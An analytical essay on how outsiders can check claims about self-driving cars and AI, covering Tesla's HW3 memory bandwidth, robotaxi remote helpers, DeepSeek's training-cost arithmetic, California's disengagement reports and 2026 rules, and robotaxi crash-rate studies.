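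At the shareholder meeting on December 3, 2026, Musk said that Tesla had planned for AI4 to have about three times HW3's bandwidth, but that a fault in HW3's network controller, which uses another company's design, had slowed HW3 down. Tesla's published figures, 68 gigabytes per second for each HW3 chip and 224 for AI4, do differ by a factor of about three. If HW3 has only an eighth of AI4's bandwidth, it runs at 28 gigabytes per second, 41% of its published figure. WinFuture's *Tesla* (2026) puts the number of affected cars at about four million.

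Memory bandwidth matters because a neural network is mostly a long list of numbers, called weights, that the chip multiplies by the incoming data. A large network doesn't fit in the small, fast memory on the chip itself. The chip therefore has to fetch the weights from separate memory every time it runs the network, and bandwidth is the amount it can fetch per second. If a car has to run its network 20 times a second, each chip has these limits:

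| Computer | Memory bandwidth | Largest set of weights it can read 20 times a second |
|---|---|---|
| HW3, as published in 2019 | 68 GB/s | 3.4 GB |
| HW3, as Musk described it in 2026 | 28 GB/s | 1.4 GB |
| AI4 | 224 GB/s | 11.2 GB |

The limits are tighter for some kinds of network. According to Dolphin Research's notes on the April call, Musk called bandwidth the key bottleneck, "especially" for autoregressive transformers. These networks build their output one piece at a time, each depending on those before it, and the chip has to read the weights again for every piece. If one driving decision took ten pieces, the HW3 limit would fall from 1.4 GB to 140 MB. Faster arithmetic would not help, because an HW3 chip can already perform about 72 trillion operations a second, and if it used each one-byte weight only once per fetch, 28 GB/s would allow only 56 billion, less than 0.1% of its capacity.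 The image-recognition networks common when Tesla designed HW3 need much less memory bandwidth, because they apply each weight at many places in a picture.

Engineers can work around the bandwidth limit by storing weights with fewer digits or by training a small network to imitate a large one. HW3 cars run a reduced version of Tesla's software, FSD v14 Lite, while AI4 cars have v15. The bandwidth figure shows that HW3 can't run the larger networks Tesla now relies on, but it doesn't prove on its own that HW3 could never drive unsupervised. That conclusion also depends on Musk's own statement.

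Tesla's claim that its cars had enough computing power had failed once by 2019 and was in obvious trouble well before Musk gave it up. Outsiders already had reason to doubt it in 2016, because nobody could know how much computing power an unwritten program would need. The free HW3 upgrades were much stronger evidence, since a company has no reason to pay for new computers in old cars if the existing ones are good enough. A faster computer in new cars proves little, because phone makers also release a faster chip every year. Electrek also describes a court case in which a judge made Tesla pay for an upgrade after an owner pointed to the 2016 promise. From 2023, anyone who compared the published bandwidths could see that software written to fill AI4's memory would not fit on HW3 without cuts.

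The faulty controller was different, because a specification gives the bandwidth a chip should reach, which may be more than it does reach. Tom's Hardware counted 12 memory packages in a picture of Tesla's coming AI5 chip and concluded that, if they are a common type of graphics memory, the chip's bandwidth is between 768 and 1,536 GB/s. This is a sensible estimate, but the same method would have confirmed 68 GB/s for HW3, more than twice the real figure. Musk didn't say when Tesla had discovered the fault, according to *影响全球约400万辆特斯拉汽车，马斯克承认HW3硬件有缺陷* (2026), a report by the Chinese technology site IT之家.

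AI4 may prove inadequate for driving without supervision, as HW3 did. Tesla plans a version with twice the memory, which Electrek (2026) took as a sign that the company's engineers already found AI4 limiting, and customers' AI4 cars still need a driver who watches the road. But AI5 will not reach volume production until about the second quarter of 2027, so Tesla's robotaxis must be running on AI4 or something close to it.

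### What Tesla's robotaxis settle

Cars with cameras and no lidar can carry passengers without a driver aboard, which some skeptics said would never be possible. Tesla began its taxi service in June 2025 with 10 to 12 supervised cars. Kothari reports in *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles* that a crowd-sourced tracker counted more than 1,300 by December 2026. They include the two-seat Cybercab, which carries passengers in Austin and Dallas and has no steering wheel or pedals. A photograph of its interior is enough to show that nobody inside can steer.

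The more careful skeptics said that cameras alone would not be safe enough, and the robotaxis' record does not yet show whether they were right. A camera-only fleet that caused a death every 20 million miles, four times the American average, would still have a 61% chance of driving 10 million miles without one. Tesla has also not said how many of its miles were supervised. Most of its robotaxis are in Texas and Florida, which have fewer restrictions on driverless cars, so the fleet's size partly reflects the law. Comparing Tesla with Waymo does not isolate the effect of the sensors either, because Waymo also uses detailed maps and different software. It would be more informative if Tesla added lidar to its taxis or Waymo removed it, because the company would be acting on internal data that outsiders cannot see.

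Waymo also disputes Tesla's route to driverless operation. In an August 2026 post, it describes improving a driver-assistance system until it can drive alone as a "false summit". It argues that a human supervisor unconsciously smooths over awkward situations, so a system meets its real difficulties only when it has sole responsibility. Waymo concludes that driverless cars need a purpose-built system and experience with nobody at the wheel. The post doesn't mention Tesla, but Electrek's *Waymo takes a shot at Tesla’s self-driving* reads it as a rebuke to the company, whose robotaxi business grew out of its driver-assistance software. In Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026), Srikanth Thirumalai, Waymo's vice president of onboard software, extends the criticism to competitors' "end-to-end" systems, in which one AI model does everything from reading the sensors to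 steering. He says that even the best models hallucinate and that a car can't "hit refresh".

Waymo is a competitor with an obvious interest in this conclusion, but the part about supervision is sound. When a driver brakes a second early, no one can see what the car would have done, so a billion supervised miles can't establish how the car behaves alone. The claim that a driver-assistance system cannot grow into a driverless one looks weaker, since Tesla now has cars without steering wheels on the road. But besides accumulating customers' miles, Tesla started with a small supervised fleet, and Musk told investors in April that every new region needed its own checks for odd signs, complex junctions and severe weather. That is close to how Waymo expands. As of December 2026, Tesla has not reached driverless operation in the cars its customers drive.

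### The people behind a driverless car

People who help a self-driving car are part of its equipment, and a company can move them out of sight. How much a service depends on them varies with what they do.

| Helper | What the person does | What an outsider can look for |
|---|---|---|
| Safety driver | Watches the road and can take over | Someone in a front seat |
| Chase car | Follows, ready to intervene or recover the car | The same vehicle behind on every trip |
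| Remote driver | Steers from a distance | Job advertisements for remote operators; as many operators as moving cars |
| Remote assistant | Answers the car's questions or gives it permission | A car that pauses and then moves off; the number of assistants per moving car |
| Roadside helper | Shuts doors, tows or resets cars | Gig-work listings; staff arriving at stopped cars |

A car with empty front seats can still have its own human driver. Brooks, in *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, wrote in the summer of 2026 that Tesla's gold-painted robotaxis all had human drivers, either inside or in a chase car right behind, so Tesla had not yet replaced the taxi driver. Riders and passers-by can check this by filming several trips, since a chase car has to stay close to be useful. At Tesla's December shareholder meeting, Musk said that staff move stuck Cybercabs remotely and that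 the software for owners to do this isn't ready, according to Modern Robotics & A.I.'s *Tesla's 2026 shareholder meeting* (2026). The taxi service can therefore rely on staff that a private buyer would not have. Musk's statement doesn't include how often cars get stuck, which matters more than whether remote driving exists.

Brooks describes three groups of people who support Waymo's cars. One talks to riders, another can give a car commands, such as to proceed through a junction where the power is out, and gig workers close doors that passengers leave open. He considers this a watered-down version of what the industry promised. Level 4 permits such help as long as the car does the driving, so the important question is how much of the driving the people do.

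Staffing figures limit how much of the driving Waymo's remote assistants could be doing. xnx's *Advice, not control* (2026), a Hacker News discussion of a Waymo post with that title, gives about 70 remote assistants on duty at any time, 3,000 cars and 4 million miles a week. That is 43 cars per assistant, but as one commenter there objected, many of the cars are parked. Mileage is a better guide. At an average of 25 miles an hour, 4 million miles take 160,000 hours, which means about 950 cars are moving at any moment, or 14 per assistant. Even if all 70 did nothing but steer, they could drive only about 7% of the miles. If the cars average 15 miles an hour, more of them are on the road at once and the limit drops to about 4%. So if Waymo's numbers are right, its cars can't be remote-controlled in the ordinary sense, but the figures don't show how often a car would get stuck without help.

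Cruise, the robotaxi company owned by General Motors, shows why that second question matters. In November 2023 the *New York Times* reported that Cruise had 1.5 operations workers per vehicle and that they intervened every 2.5 to 5 miles. Its chief executive, Kyle Vogt, replied that cars were receiving remote assistance 2 to 4% of the time. Both could be true, because many short interventions can add up to little time. The worker count covers more jobs than Waymo's 70, so the two aren't comparable, but it suggests Cruise was saving little or no labor. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxis in December 2024.

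Dependence on human helpers also shows when many cars need help at once. In December 2025 a power cut in San Francisco darkened traffic lights, and Waymo cars stopped in the streets. Waymo explained that its cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop but sometimes ask a person to confirm, and that the outage had produced a surge of requests. The cars could drive without a remote driver, but during the outage some could not carry on without a remote assistant. On an ordinary day, with enough staff, a passenger would hardly have noticed this dependence.

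### DeepSeek's training cost

For language models, the equivalent of visible equipment is the number of chips and the hours they ran. In December 2024 the Chinese company DeepSeek published a technical report estimating that its V3 model cost $5.576 million to train. Many readers took this as the cost of building a model that could compete with the best American ones. On January 27, 2025, as investors reacted to DeepSeek's progress, the chipmaker Nvidia lost nearly $600 billion in market value.

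Anyone can redo DeepSeek's calculation of its training cost. DeepSeek said that the main training run took 180,000 GPU-hours (hours of work by one chip) for every trillion tokens, or fragments of text. For 14.8 trillion tokens, that makes 2,664,000. Extending the length of text the model could handle took another 119,000, and the final stage, which taught it to follow instructions, took 5,000. The total is 2,788,000 GPU-hours, which comes to $5.576 million at DeepSeek's assumed rental price of $2 an hour. On its 2,048 Nvidia H800 chips, the main run would have lasted about 54 days.

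Some skeptics suspected that DeepSeek had secretly used far more computing power than it reported. Outsiders can check this against the model's published size. Training takes roughly six operations per active weight per token, and V3 uses 37 billion of its 671 billion weights for each token, so training on 14.8 trillion tokens takes about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations. Spread over the reported GPU-hours for the main run, this is about 340 trillion operations per second per chip. That is roughly a third of an H800's peak speed in 16-bit arithmetic and a sixth of its peak in the 8-bit arithmetic that DeepSeek used for much of the work. Both are ordinary rates for a large training run, so the reported GPU-hours are plausible without hidden chips.

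DeepSeek said in the same passage, though, that the cost figure covered only the official training run and excluded earlier research and experiments on the model's design, algorithms and data. A rental price also leaves out staff and the cost of owning the chips. At an assumed $30,000 each, 2,048 chips would cost about $61 million to buy. The research firm SemiAnalysis estimated in January 2025 that DeepSeek had spent well over $500 million on GPUs during its history. A competitor that already had the finished method might repeat the run for about $6 million, but that amount would not cover developing the method.

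## Disengagement reports

A passer-by can see that a test car has a safety driver, but not how often the driver takes over. California made companies report that number for more than a decade. Under rules adopted in 2014, every company with a permit to test self-driving cars on public roads had to send the Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) a yearly list of its disengagements and the miles its cars had driven themselves. Hardly any other state asked for anything similar. The DMV released the filings early each year, and reporters ranked the companies by miles per disengagement.

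The California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026), a background paper for a hearing, gives the old definition of a disengagement. Companies had to report each time self-driving mode went off because the technology failed, and each time safe operation required the test driver to take control immediately. For cars with no driver, they had to report each time safety required switching the technology off.

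The word "required" gave companies a lot of discretion over which disengagements counted. In *California Disengagement Reports reveal tidbits*, Templeton (2021), a consultant who worked on Google's self-driving project until 2013 and still owns Google stock, describes why disengagements happen. A safety driver may take over to prevent a crash, or may fear a crash that was never going to happen. The driver may also step in because the car is holding up traffic or because the shift is over. The software may ask for help because a diagnostic check failed. Preventing a crash clearly counts and ending a shift clearly doesn't, but companies differed on the cases in between.

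Waymo replayed its takeovers in simulation and left out of its reports those in which nothing bad would have happened. Suppose drivers take over 100 times in 100,000 miles, and simulation suggests that ten of those takeovers prevented something dangerous. Reporting all 100 gives one disengagement per 1,000 miles, while reporting only the ten gives one per 10,000. Templeton thinks Waymo's method is probably the right one, because safety drivers should feel free to take over whenever they are in doubt. But outsiders can't rerun the simulations.

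Companies also did not have to report tests on private roads, in other states or in simulation, or tests of systems below SAE Level 3, the lowest level at which the car drives itself and a person only has to be ready to take over when asked. The rule also didn't cover cars operating under a deployment permit, which allows a commercial service, so a company's driving dropped out of the reports as it moved from testing to carrying passengers.

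### Easy miles and hard miles

Suppose two companies have identical systems that average one disengagement per 30,000 miles on easy roads, such as quiet suburban streets, and one per 1,000 miles on hard roads, such as a crowded downtown. Company A does 90% of its driving on easy roads. In 100,000 miles it has 3 disengagements on easy roads and 10 on hard ones, or one per 7,700 miles. Company B does 90% of its driving on hard roads and has about 90 disengagements over the same distance, or one per 1,100 miles, which makes its system look about seven times worse.

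A worse system can even have a better figure. Suppose company C's system disengages twice as often as A's on both kinds of road, but C does 99% of its driving on easy ones. C will report one disengagement per 11,600 miles, which is 50% more miles per disengagement than A reports.

Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor at the University of South Carolina, called comparing companies by disengagement rates "worse than meaningless" because of the incentives it creates. According to Stanford CIS's *Everyone hates California's self-driving car reports*, he said he could look good by registering in California and never testing there, and even better by driving easy freeway miles in the state and doing his real testing elsewhere.

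The companies mostly agreed with him. Claims Journal reported in February 2020 that Waymo said the metric gave no relevant insight into its system, and that Kyle Vogt of Cruise called it a "myth" that disengagements show whether a car is ready for commercial service. Chris Urmson, head of the self-driving company Aurora, said pressure over the rate could make safety drivers reluctant to engage the system at a difficult moment. These companies had an interest in playing down an unflattering public number, but the arithmetic supports their criticism. Jim McPherson, a transportation lawyer, considered some of their objections valid and others "disingenuous", because companies were not adequately explaining the circumstances of each disengagement, as the rule required. A year after Vogt's remark, Cruise announced on its blog that it had no reportable disengagements in the last three months of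 2020, and called this a tenfold improvement.

The best defense of the reports was that the public had nothing better. Claims Journal called them the only standardized measure of the technology available to the public in the United States. Hawkins, the reporter who interviewed Smith, wrote that the reports could feel like the only "scrap of transparency" most people got. Despite their distortions, the reports can also show very large gaps between companies, as those for 2020 do.

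### Waymo and Cruise in 2020

The 2020 filing year ran from December 2019 to November 2020. *Cruise, Waymo lead way in Calif. autonomous vehicle testing* (Crowe, 2021) lists the results for 29 companies. The table shows six of them, with the range of true disengagement rates compatible with each count, assuming they occur at random.

| Company | Miles | Disengagements | Miles per disengagement | 95% range |
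|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | 628,839 | 21 | 29,945 | 20,000 to 48,000 |
| Cruise | 770,049 | 27 | 28,520 | 20,000 to 43,000 |
| AutoX | 40,734 | 2 | 20,367 | 5,600 to 168,000 |
| Zoox | 102,521 | 63 | 1,627 | 1,300 to 2,100 |
| Apple | 18,805 | 130 | 145 | 120 to 170 |
| Toyota | 2,875 | 1,215 | 2.4 | 2.2 to 2.5 |

Waymo's rate was about 12,000 times better than Toyota's. Easy roads and a lenient reporting rule might make one of two equal systems look ten or even a hundred times better, but not 12,000 times. A reader could safely conclude that what Toyota was testing in California was nowhere near driverless operation. AutoX's third place meant much less, because one more disengagement would have cut its figure by a third.

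Waymo and Cruise looked equal, but three years later they were far from it. On October 2, 2023, a human hit-and-run driver in San Francisco knocked a pedestrian into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The Cruise car stopped, then drove on and dragged her 20 feet. The DMV took away Cruise's driverless permits that month, after claims that the company had shown officials a video of the crash and paused it before the dragging began. Cruise never got the permits back. At the end of 2023, Waymo was still carrying paying passengers in San Francisco without drivers. According to the State Assembly's paper, Waymo drove 61.5 million miles in California from 2023 through September 2025.

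Nobody could have foreseen this from the 2020 reports. They measured how often safety drivers took over, while Cruise's crash depended on what a car with no safety driver did after a collision. The reports also covered too few miles to include many serious events. Human drivers are in an injury crash roughly once every 1.5 million miles, according to Templeton's *What do California disengagement reports tell us?* (Robohub, 2019), so they would probably have had none over Waymo's or Cruise's 2020 mileage.

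The reports did show which two companies were ahead. In the 2019 article, Templeton called disengagements a "messy statistic" but wrote that only Waymo and Cruise had numbers suggesting real capability. In August 2023, they were the two companies that California allowed to charge for driverless rides across San Francisco at any hour. By then, the city's own evidence was more useful for telling the two apart. That month, Cruise cars blocked emergency responders and froze at intersections, one collided with a fire truck, and Cruise agreed with the DMV to halve its fleet.

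### Companies missing from the reports

In the 2020 filing year, 34 companies with permits reported no testing at all. A company may be missing from the data because it has nothing to test, tests in another state, or classes its system as driver assistance. These explanations support different conclusions about what the company's cars can do.

Tesla holds a permit but has been absent from the reports for most of their history. CBT News counts 562 autonomous test miles in California since 2016 and none since 2019. About 550 of them are in the filing for 2016, the year of its staged video. The other 12 came from one demonstration drive around its Palo Alto headquarters in April 2019, with no disengagements. Meanwhile, Tesla's customers were using its Full Self-Driving software on ordinary roads, but their miles didn't count because the software was Level 2.

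Templeton recounts that Uber's self-driving unit once made a similar argument, telling the DMV that cars with a safety driver were only driver-assistance systems until the day the driver left. The DMV rejected this and threatened to revoke the cars' registrations. Templeton thought Tesla could defend the classification for its customers, but was probably bending the rules if its own engineers ever tested the system. Tesla's marketing implied more autonomy than the classification did. California DMV's *Tesla Takes Corrective Action to Avoid DMV Suspension* (2026) reports a December 2025 finding that Tesla's use of the terms "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving" was misleading. An outsider could have relied instead on the classification Tesla gave regulators, because customers did have to supervise the software.

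Tesla's lack of logged test miles is strongest as evidence about a narrower claim, that a driverless taxi service in California was months away, subject to regulators' approval. Aaj TV's *Tesla touts California robotaxis but does nothing to get permits* (2026), a Reuters story, reports that Musk had said this repeatedly for more than a year. DMV records showed that in 2025 Tesla logged no autonomous test miles in the state for the sixth year in a row, and a state spokesperson said the company had done nothing to secure approval. Documented testing is part of getting that approval. Waymo recorded more than 13 million test miles and obtained seven approvals between 2014 and 2023, according to EVXL's *Tesla vs. Waymo* (2026).

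Since April 2026, California has required 50,000 test miles with a safety driver and another 50,000 without one before a company can apply to run a commercial service with ordinary cars. Fifty cars driving 100 miles a day would finish each stage in ten days. Under the California DMV's *Order to Adopt*, miles from other states can count only for heavy trucks, so Tesla's driving in Texas doesn't count. A company that expected to launch within months would almost certainly have started logging miles. Tesla's total of zero is much weaker evidence about whether its cars could have handled the streets.

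### The figures of February 2026

The last full set of disengagement reports came out on February 20, 2026. California DMV's *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California Logged More Than 9 Million Test Miles* (2026) covers December 2024 through November 2025 and reports that 4.192 million of the miles were driverless. The DMV warned, as it had in earlier years, that the reports "are not designed for comparative analysis across companies".

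Even total test miles are hard to interpret. They fell from 9.07 million in 2023, according to The Robot Report's *Autonomous vehicles drove more than 9M miles in California in 2023* (2024), to 4.5 million in 2024, according to California DMV's *Over 4 Million Test Miles Logged by Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders* (2025), and then rose again. The total fell because Cruise had lost its driverless permits and Waymo's commercial miles did not count, not because the technology got worse. Waymo's 61.5 million miles in California were nearly three times the test miles of all companies in the three years' reports combined.

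Consumer Watchdog, an advocacy group that opposed an Uber ballot measure on legal liability, compared the companies anyway. Its *New CA DMV Numbers* lists one disengagement per 60,682 miles for Zoox, one per 19,234 for Waymo and one per 646 for Nuro. The three companies' miles add up to 4.7 million, about the total minus the driverless miles, so these rates are evidently for cars with safety drivers.

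Zoox's figure is three times better than Waymo's, but differences in the roads they drive on could easily produce that gap. Waymo's figure was a third lower than in 2020, even though it had since built a service with more than a million passenger trips a month in California. A company whose cars already handle the easier roads may use its safety drivers mainly where the cars still have trouble, so its figure can fall as its system improves.

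Nuro's rate was 94 times worse than Zoox's and 30 times worse than Waymo's, which is harder to explain by the choice of roads. It had also worsened from one disengagement per 2,044 miles the year before. This is moderate evidence that Nuro was behind, but poor evidence for the group's suggestion that Uber's planned service with Nuro would be reckless, because a company can change what it tests or how strictly it reports from one year to the next.

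### The rules of April 2026

On April 28, 2026, the California DMV adopted regulations that abolished disengagement reports. Its *Final Statement of Reasons* says that disengagements "did not provide meaningful safety insights" because they included takeovers for voluntary or routine reasons. Industry commenters had argued this and proposed reporting system failures instead, and the department agreed with them.

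California DMV's *AV Reporting Requirements* (2026) describes the replacement. Monthly reports began on August 26, 2026, and the first quarterly reports were due by September 30.

| Event or figure | Testing with a safety driver | Driverless testing | Commercial deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| System failure after which a person takes over | Monthly | Not required | Quarterly, mainly for Level 3 cars |
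| Immobilization | Not required | Monthly | Quarterly |
| Hard braking | Monthly | Monthly | Not required |
| Miles driven | Monthly | Monthly | Quarterly |

An immobilization occurs when a driverless car stops in a traffic lane and can't continue unless someone retrieves it or drives it, in person or remotely. The company must report how long the car was stuck, whether it blocked an emergency vehicle, and whether several of its cars were stuck at once. Previously, the DMV learned of such events only from news reports and social media. Hard braking means slowing by at least 3 meters per second, at more than 5 meters per second squared (about half the acceleration of gravity) for at least half a second, where the speed limit is at least 35 miles an hour. The Assembly's paper explains the interest in braking by citing a study in which 58% of the self-driving crashes reported to the DMV from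 2018 to 2022 were rear-end collisions.

The biggest improvement is that a company's record no longer ends when its commercial service begins. The rules also define hard braking by measurements, so a company has less room to decide what counts. Police officers can now issue a notice when a self-driving car breaks a traffic law, which gives the DMV some evidence that does not come from the company. The department may also consider media reports and the manufacturer's demonstrations when deciding whether a vehicle is autonomous. That could make it harder for a company to tell the public that a car is self-driving while telling the state that it only has driver assistance.

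But the system-failure report may reveal less than the disengagement report did. A system failure is a malfunction that prevents the system from reliably doing its part of the driving "on a sustained basis". Suppose a car's software is working normally but misjudges a cyclist, and the safety driver brakes. The old rule required the company to report the takeover because it was needed for safety, but under the new rule the company could argue that nothing had malfunctioned. The definition of an immobilization also excludes cars that move off after advice from a remote assistant, so the reports won't show how often a fleet needs that help.

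Companies still report on themselves, and driver-assistance systems are still exempt. Testing outside California appears only when truck makers use it to support an application. The reports give coordinates for test vehicles' failures, immobilizations and braking events. If the DMV publishes these, outsiders could sort the events by whether they happened on easy or hard roads. Calculating a rate for each kind of road would also require the miles driven on it, and the DMV describes only total miles for each permit.

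The new regulations also let the DMV restrict where a fleet may drive, whereas before it could only suspend or revoke a permit. On November 17, 2026, the DMV banned Waymo from the state's freeways, calling its cars an "imminent hazard" after recent incidents (Kelety 2026, *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*). Waymo then paused freeway driving in all five areas where it had offered it (Aguilar Prieto 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*). Waymo did not have to report how often the cars in its passenger service had braked hard on California's freeways, because the braking rule covers only test vehicles.

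## Crash rates and mileage claims

Takeovers and hard braking matter mostly as warnings of crashes, which outsiders can also count directly. Since 2021 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road-safety regulator, has required companies to report crashes anywhere in the United States, whether the car was being tested or carrying a paying passenger. To calculate a crash rate, outsiders also need the miles driven, which the federal rule does not require companies to report. To judge that rate, they need a comparable figure for human drivers. Most arguments about robotaxi safety are about the crash count, the mileage, or the human figure.

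### What the federal reports count

NHTSA's rule, the Standing General Order, covers any reportable crash in which the automation was engaged within the previous 30 seconds, so it includes crashes where the system switched off just before impact. Until June 2025, companies had to report almost any physical contact, and one filed a report because a car had scraped its underside while turning into a parking lot. The current version sets damage thresholds closer to those for police reports.

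Human drivers report a much smaller share of their crashes than robotaxi companies do. Many states require a police report only for an injury or for damage above about $1,000, and NHTSA estimates that more than half of all US crashes and about a third of injury crashes go unreported. A robotaxi fleet that drove exactly like the public would therefore seem to crash much more often.

Comparisons of crash rates can also mislead when the units differ, as Waymo explains on its safety data page. If two cars each drive 100 miles and then hit each other, there has been one crash in 200 miles, but each driver has crashed once in 100 miles. Fleet operators count every crash that involves one of their cars, so the comparable human figure is crashed vehicles per mile. In 2022 the US rate was 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles, against 1.9 crashes per million miles. A critic who compares a fleet's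 rate with the second figure makes the fleet look almost twice as bad, relative to human drivers, as it is.

### The Insurance Institute's study

In *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), three researchers at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which is funded by American car insurers, compared Waymo's driverless cars with human drivers. They had no access to Waymo's internal data, so any patient outsider could have done the same work.

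The researchers began with 1,692 federal records from July 2021 to December 2024. Companies often file several updates on one crash, and two companies may both have to report it, as Cruise and General Motors did. Removing the duplicates left 977 incidents. The researchers then dropped 239 that happened off public roads, happened while a person was driving, or were not really crashes, such as a parking gate's arm coming down on a car. Two more had narratives too incomplete to use, which left 736.

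The researchers read each narrative and asked whether a reasonable person would have reported the incident to the police, ignoring the car's expensive sensors and company branding. An airbag deployment always made a crash reportable. A complaint of pain usually did not if the person left the scene. Two of the three researchers had to agree, and they settled the remaining cases by discussion. They answered yes for 80 incidents, maybe for 79 and no for 577. Counting every maybe as a yes gave 159 reportable crashes, of which 64 involved a Waymo with no driver.

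Waymo's cars had 1.28 reportable crashes per million miles over about 50 million miles without a driver. Human drivers in the same urban areas and years had 901,525 police-reported crash involvements in 222 billion miles, or 4.06 per million. Both rates exclude freeways, where Waymo did not yet operate without a driver. Waymo's rate was 68% lower (rate ratio 0.32, 95% confidence interval 0.25 to 0.40).

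Before coding, the driverless Waymos had 372 crashes, or 7.4 per million miles, which is 83% more than the human rate of 4.06. The result therefore depends on the researchers' judgment that 308 of these crashes were too minor to report. Waymo's rate would match the human rate only if they had misjudged 139 of the 308, or 45%. If they had counted only the 25 definite cases, Waymo's rate would have been 88% lower than the human one.

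Another check does not depend on the researchers' judgment. Police involvement appears in the federal records for 16% of the crashes coded no, 42% of those coded maybe and 68% of those coded yes. If those shares hold for Waymo's driverless crashes, the police were involved in about 83 of them, or 1.7 per million miles, which is still 59% below the human rate.

### Four cities

The advantage varied a good deal from place to place.

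| City | Waymo's driverless miles | Reportable crashes | Waymo, per million miles | Humans, per million miles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 28.2 million | 31 | 1.10 | 4.63 | 76% lower |
| San Francisco | 16.0 million | 25 | 1.56 | 2.40 | 35% lower |
| Los Angeles | 5.2 million | 6 | 1.16 | 4.01 | 71% lower |
| Austin | 0.6 million | 2 | 3.60 | 3.48 | 3% higher |

Austin's figure is based on two crashes, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about an eighth of the human rate to nearly four times it. The figure was no reason to worry, and later data support this. By June 2026, Waymo had driven 21 million miles there, and by its own count its injury crashes were 84% less frequent than human drivers'.

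The San Francisco comparison is probably biased against Waymo, because its cars drove in the dense city while the human figure covers the whole urban area, including Oakland. The Phoenix comparison may be biased in Waymo's favor, because Arizona drivers must report crashes that do as little as $300 of damage. Waymo's mix of cities makes little difference. If human drivers had split their miles among the four cities as Waymo did, their rate would have been 3.84, and Waymo's would still be 67% lower.

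### Where the study is weak

The companies write the narratives, and nearly all of those the researchers read were partly redacted. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, repeated the coding with a language model on a larger set of federal reports and tested how far the text can be trusted. In a sample selected much as IIHS had selected its own, the model classified 27% of crashes as possibly reportable, compared with 22% in the IIHS study. But in 46% of the crashes where another field of the record named a police agency, the model did not classify the crash as possibly reportable and the narrative never mentioned the police. The companies' wording also affected which vehicle appeared to have struck the other. In 26 crashes, the damage showed that the automated car had struck the other vehicle, but the model identified it as the striking vehicle from the narrative in only seven.

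People reading the same narratives may make similar mistakes, so findings based on the coded fields are more reliable. Jang used those fields and found that in the more serious rear-end crashes, driverless cars struck another vehicle about 12 times for every 100 times they were struck. For human drivers, the two numbers are equal. Teoh and colleagues used the narratives and found the same pattern, with Waymo's cars hitting the car ahead at a rate 91% below that of human drivers.

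Empty cars complicate the injury figures. Of the 64 Waymos in reportable crashes, 31 had nobody inside, which left fewer people to be hurt. Jang estimates that this accounts for about 42% of the gap in severity between driverless and human crashes, but it doesn't explain why driverless crashes are rarer. Waymo replies that airbags deploy whether or not anyone is aboard, and that its reduction in airbag crashes is as large as its reduction in injury crashes. That is a good answer for the overall pattern. An injury rate for cars carrying passengers would be better, but nobody publishes the mileage needed to calculate one.

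Mileage is the one number that outsiders could not check. Waymo publishes its driverless miles voluntarily, and IIHS could not calculate a rate for Cruise or Zoox because they did not publish comparable totals. It seems very unlikely that Waymo overstated its miles threefold, as it would have had to do to hide a human-level crash rate. California's new mileage reports now give regulators a second source for part of the fleet. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) quotes the institute's president, David Harkey, who accepts that the cars are safer "on a limited scale" but thinks the federal data are too poor to monitor a large expansion.

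### Waymo's own studies and the insurance claims

Waymo's page covers 271.3 million driverless miles through June 2026. It reports 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had, 82% fewer crashes in which an airbag deployed in any vehicle, and 95% fewer with a serious injury or a death. Waymo uses the same federal reports but counts only crashes with an injury or an airbag deployment, so it avoids the question of what a reasonable person would do. It also adjusts the human rate to include unreported injury crashes and to give more weight to the streets where its cars drive most.

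These choices change the crash rates a lot but barely affect the ratio between them. Waymo counts 0.67 injury crashes per million miles for its cars and 3.77 for human drivers, while IIHS counted 0.28 and 1.49. Both pairs give a reduction of just over 80%. The combination least favorable to Waymo, its own figure for its cars and the IIHS figure for human drivers, still gives a reduction of 55%.

Claims about absolute numbers are much less stable. In September 2026 Waymo announced that at least 841 people had avoided injuries because of its cars, which is the difference between the 1,023 injury crashes its human benchmark predicts and the 182 it had. With the institute's human rate, the difference is about 220. Waymo's benchmark is arguably better for the streets it uses, but the "about 80% fewer" figure is far more reliable than the count of 841 people.

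In a 2024 study, Waymo and the reinsurance company Swiss Re compared liability claims from 25.3 million driverless miles with a benchmark built from 500,000 claims and 200 billion miles of human driving. Waymo (2024) reported nine property damage claims and two bodily injury claims, where human drivers would have been expected to produce 78 and 26. Those are reductions of 88% and 92%. Because there were only two injury claims, the true reduction in injury claims could be anywhere from about 72% to 99%. Compared with human-driven cars of model years 2018 to 2021, which have better safety equipment, the reductions were still 86% and 90%.

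| Study | Who did it | What it counts | Reduction against human drivers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teoh and colleagues | Insurance Institute | Crashes a reasonable person would report | 68% |
| Teoh and colleagues | Insurance Institute | Reportable crashes with an injury | 81% |
| Waymo | Waymo | All crashes with an injury | 82% |
| Waymo | Swiss Re and Waymo | Property damage claims | 88% |
| Waymo | Swiss Re and Waymo | Bodily injury claims | 92% |

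Liability claims depend on who was at fault, so a car that other drivers run into will naturally do better on claims than on crashes. The claims data also don't rely on crash narratives or police reports. The agreement between the methods therefore supports the crash counts and the human benchmarks, but not Waymo's mileage, because every row of the table divides by the company's own mileage figures.

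Comparisons like these don't favor every robotaxi company. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024) put Waymo's driverless pilot in San Francisco at 14.1 crashes per million miles, slightly below human Uber drivers at 15.5. Cruise's pilot had 58.6 and its commercial service 63.9. All of these rates include minor contacts, so the comparison with Uber is loose. The comparison between Waymo and Cruise is closer because both companies reported under the same federal rule in the same city. Waymo had 14 crashes in a million miles and Cruise had 44 in 730,000, a difference too large to be chance. The two companies had looked equal in the disengagement reports for 2020.

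All the Waymo figures cover only some kinds of driving, a limit that headlines tend to omit. Quartz (2026) reports analysts' objection that the cars drive only on urban roads Waymo has mapped beforehand. Neither IIHS's rates nor those on Waymo's data page cover freeways, so they have no bearing on whether California was right to ban Waymo from its freeways in November.

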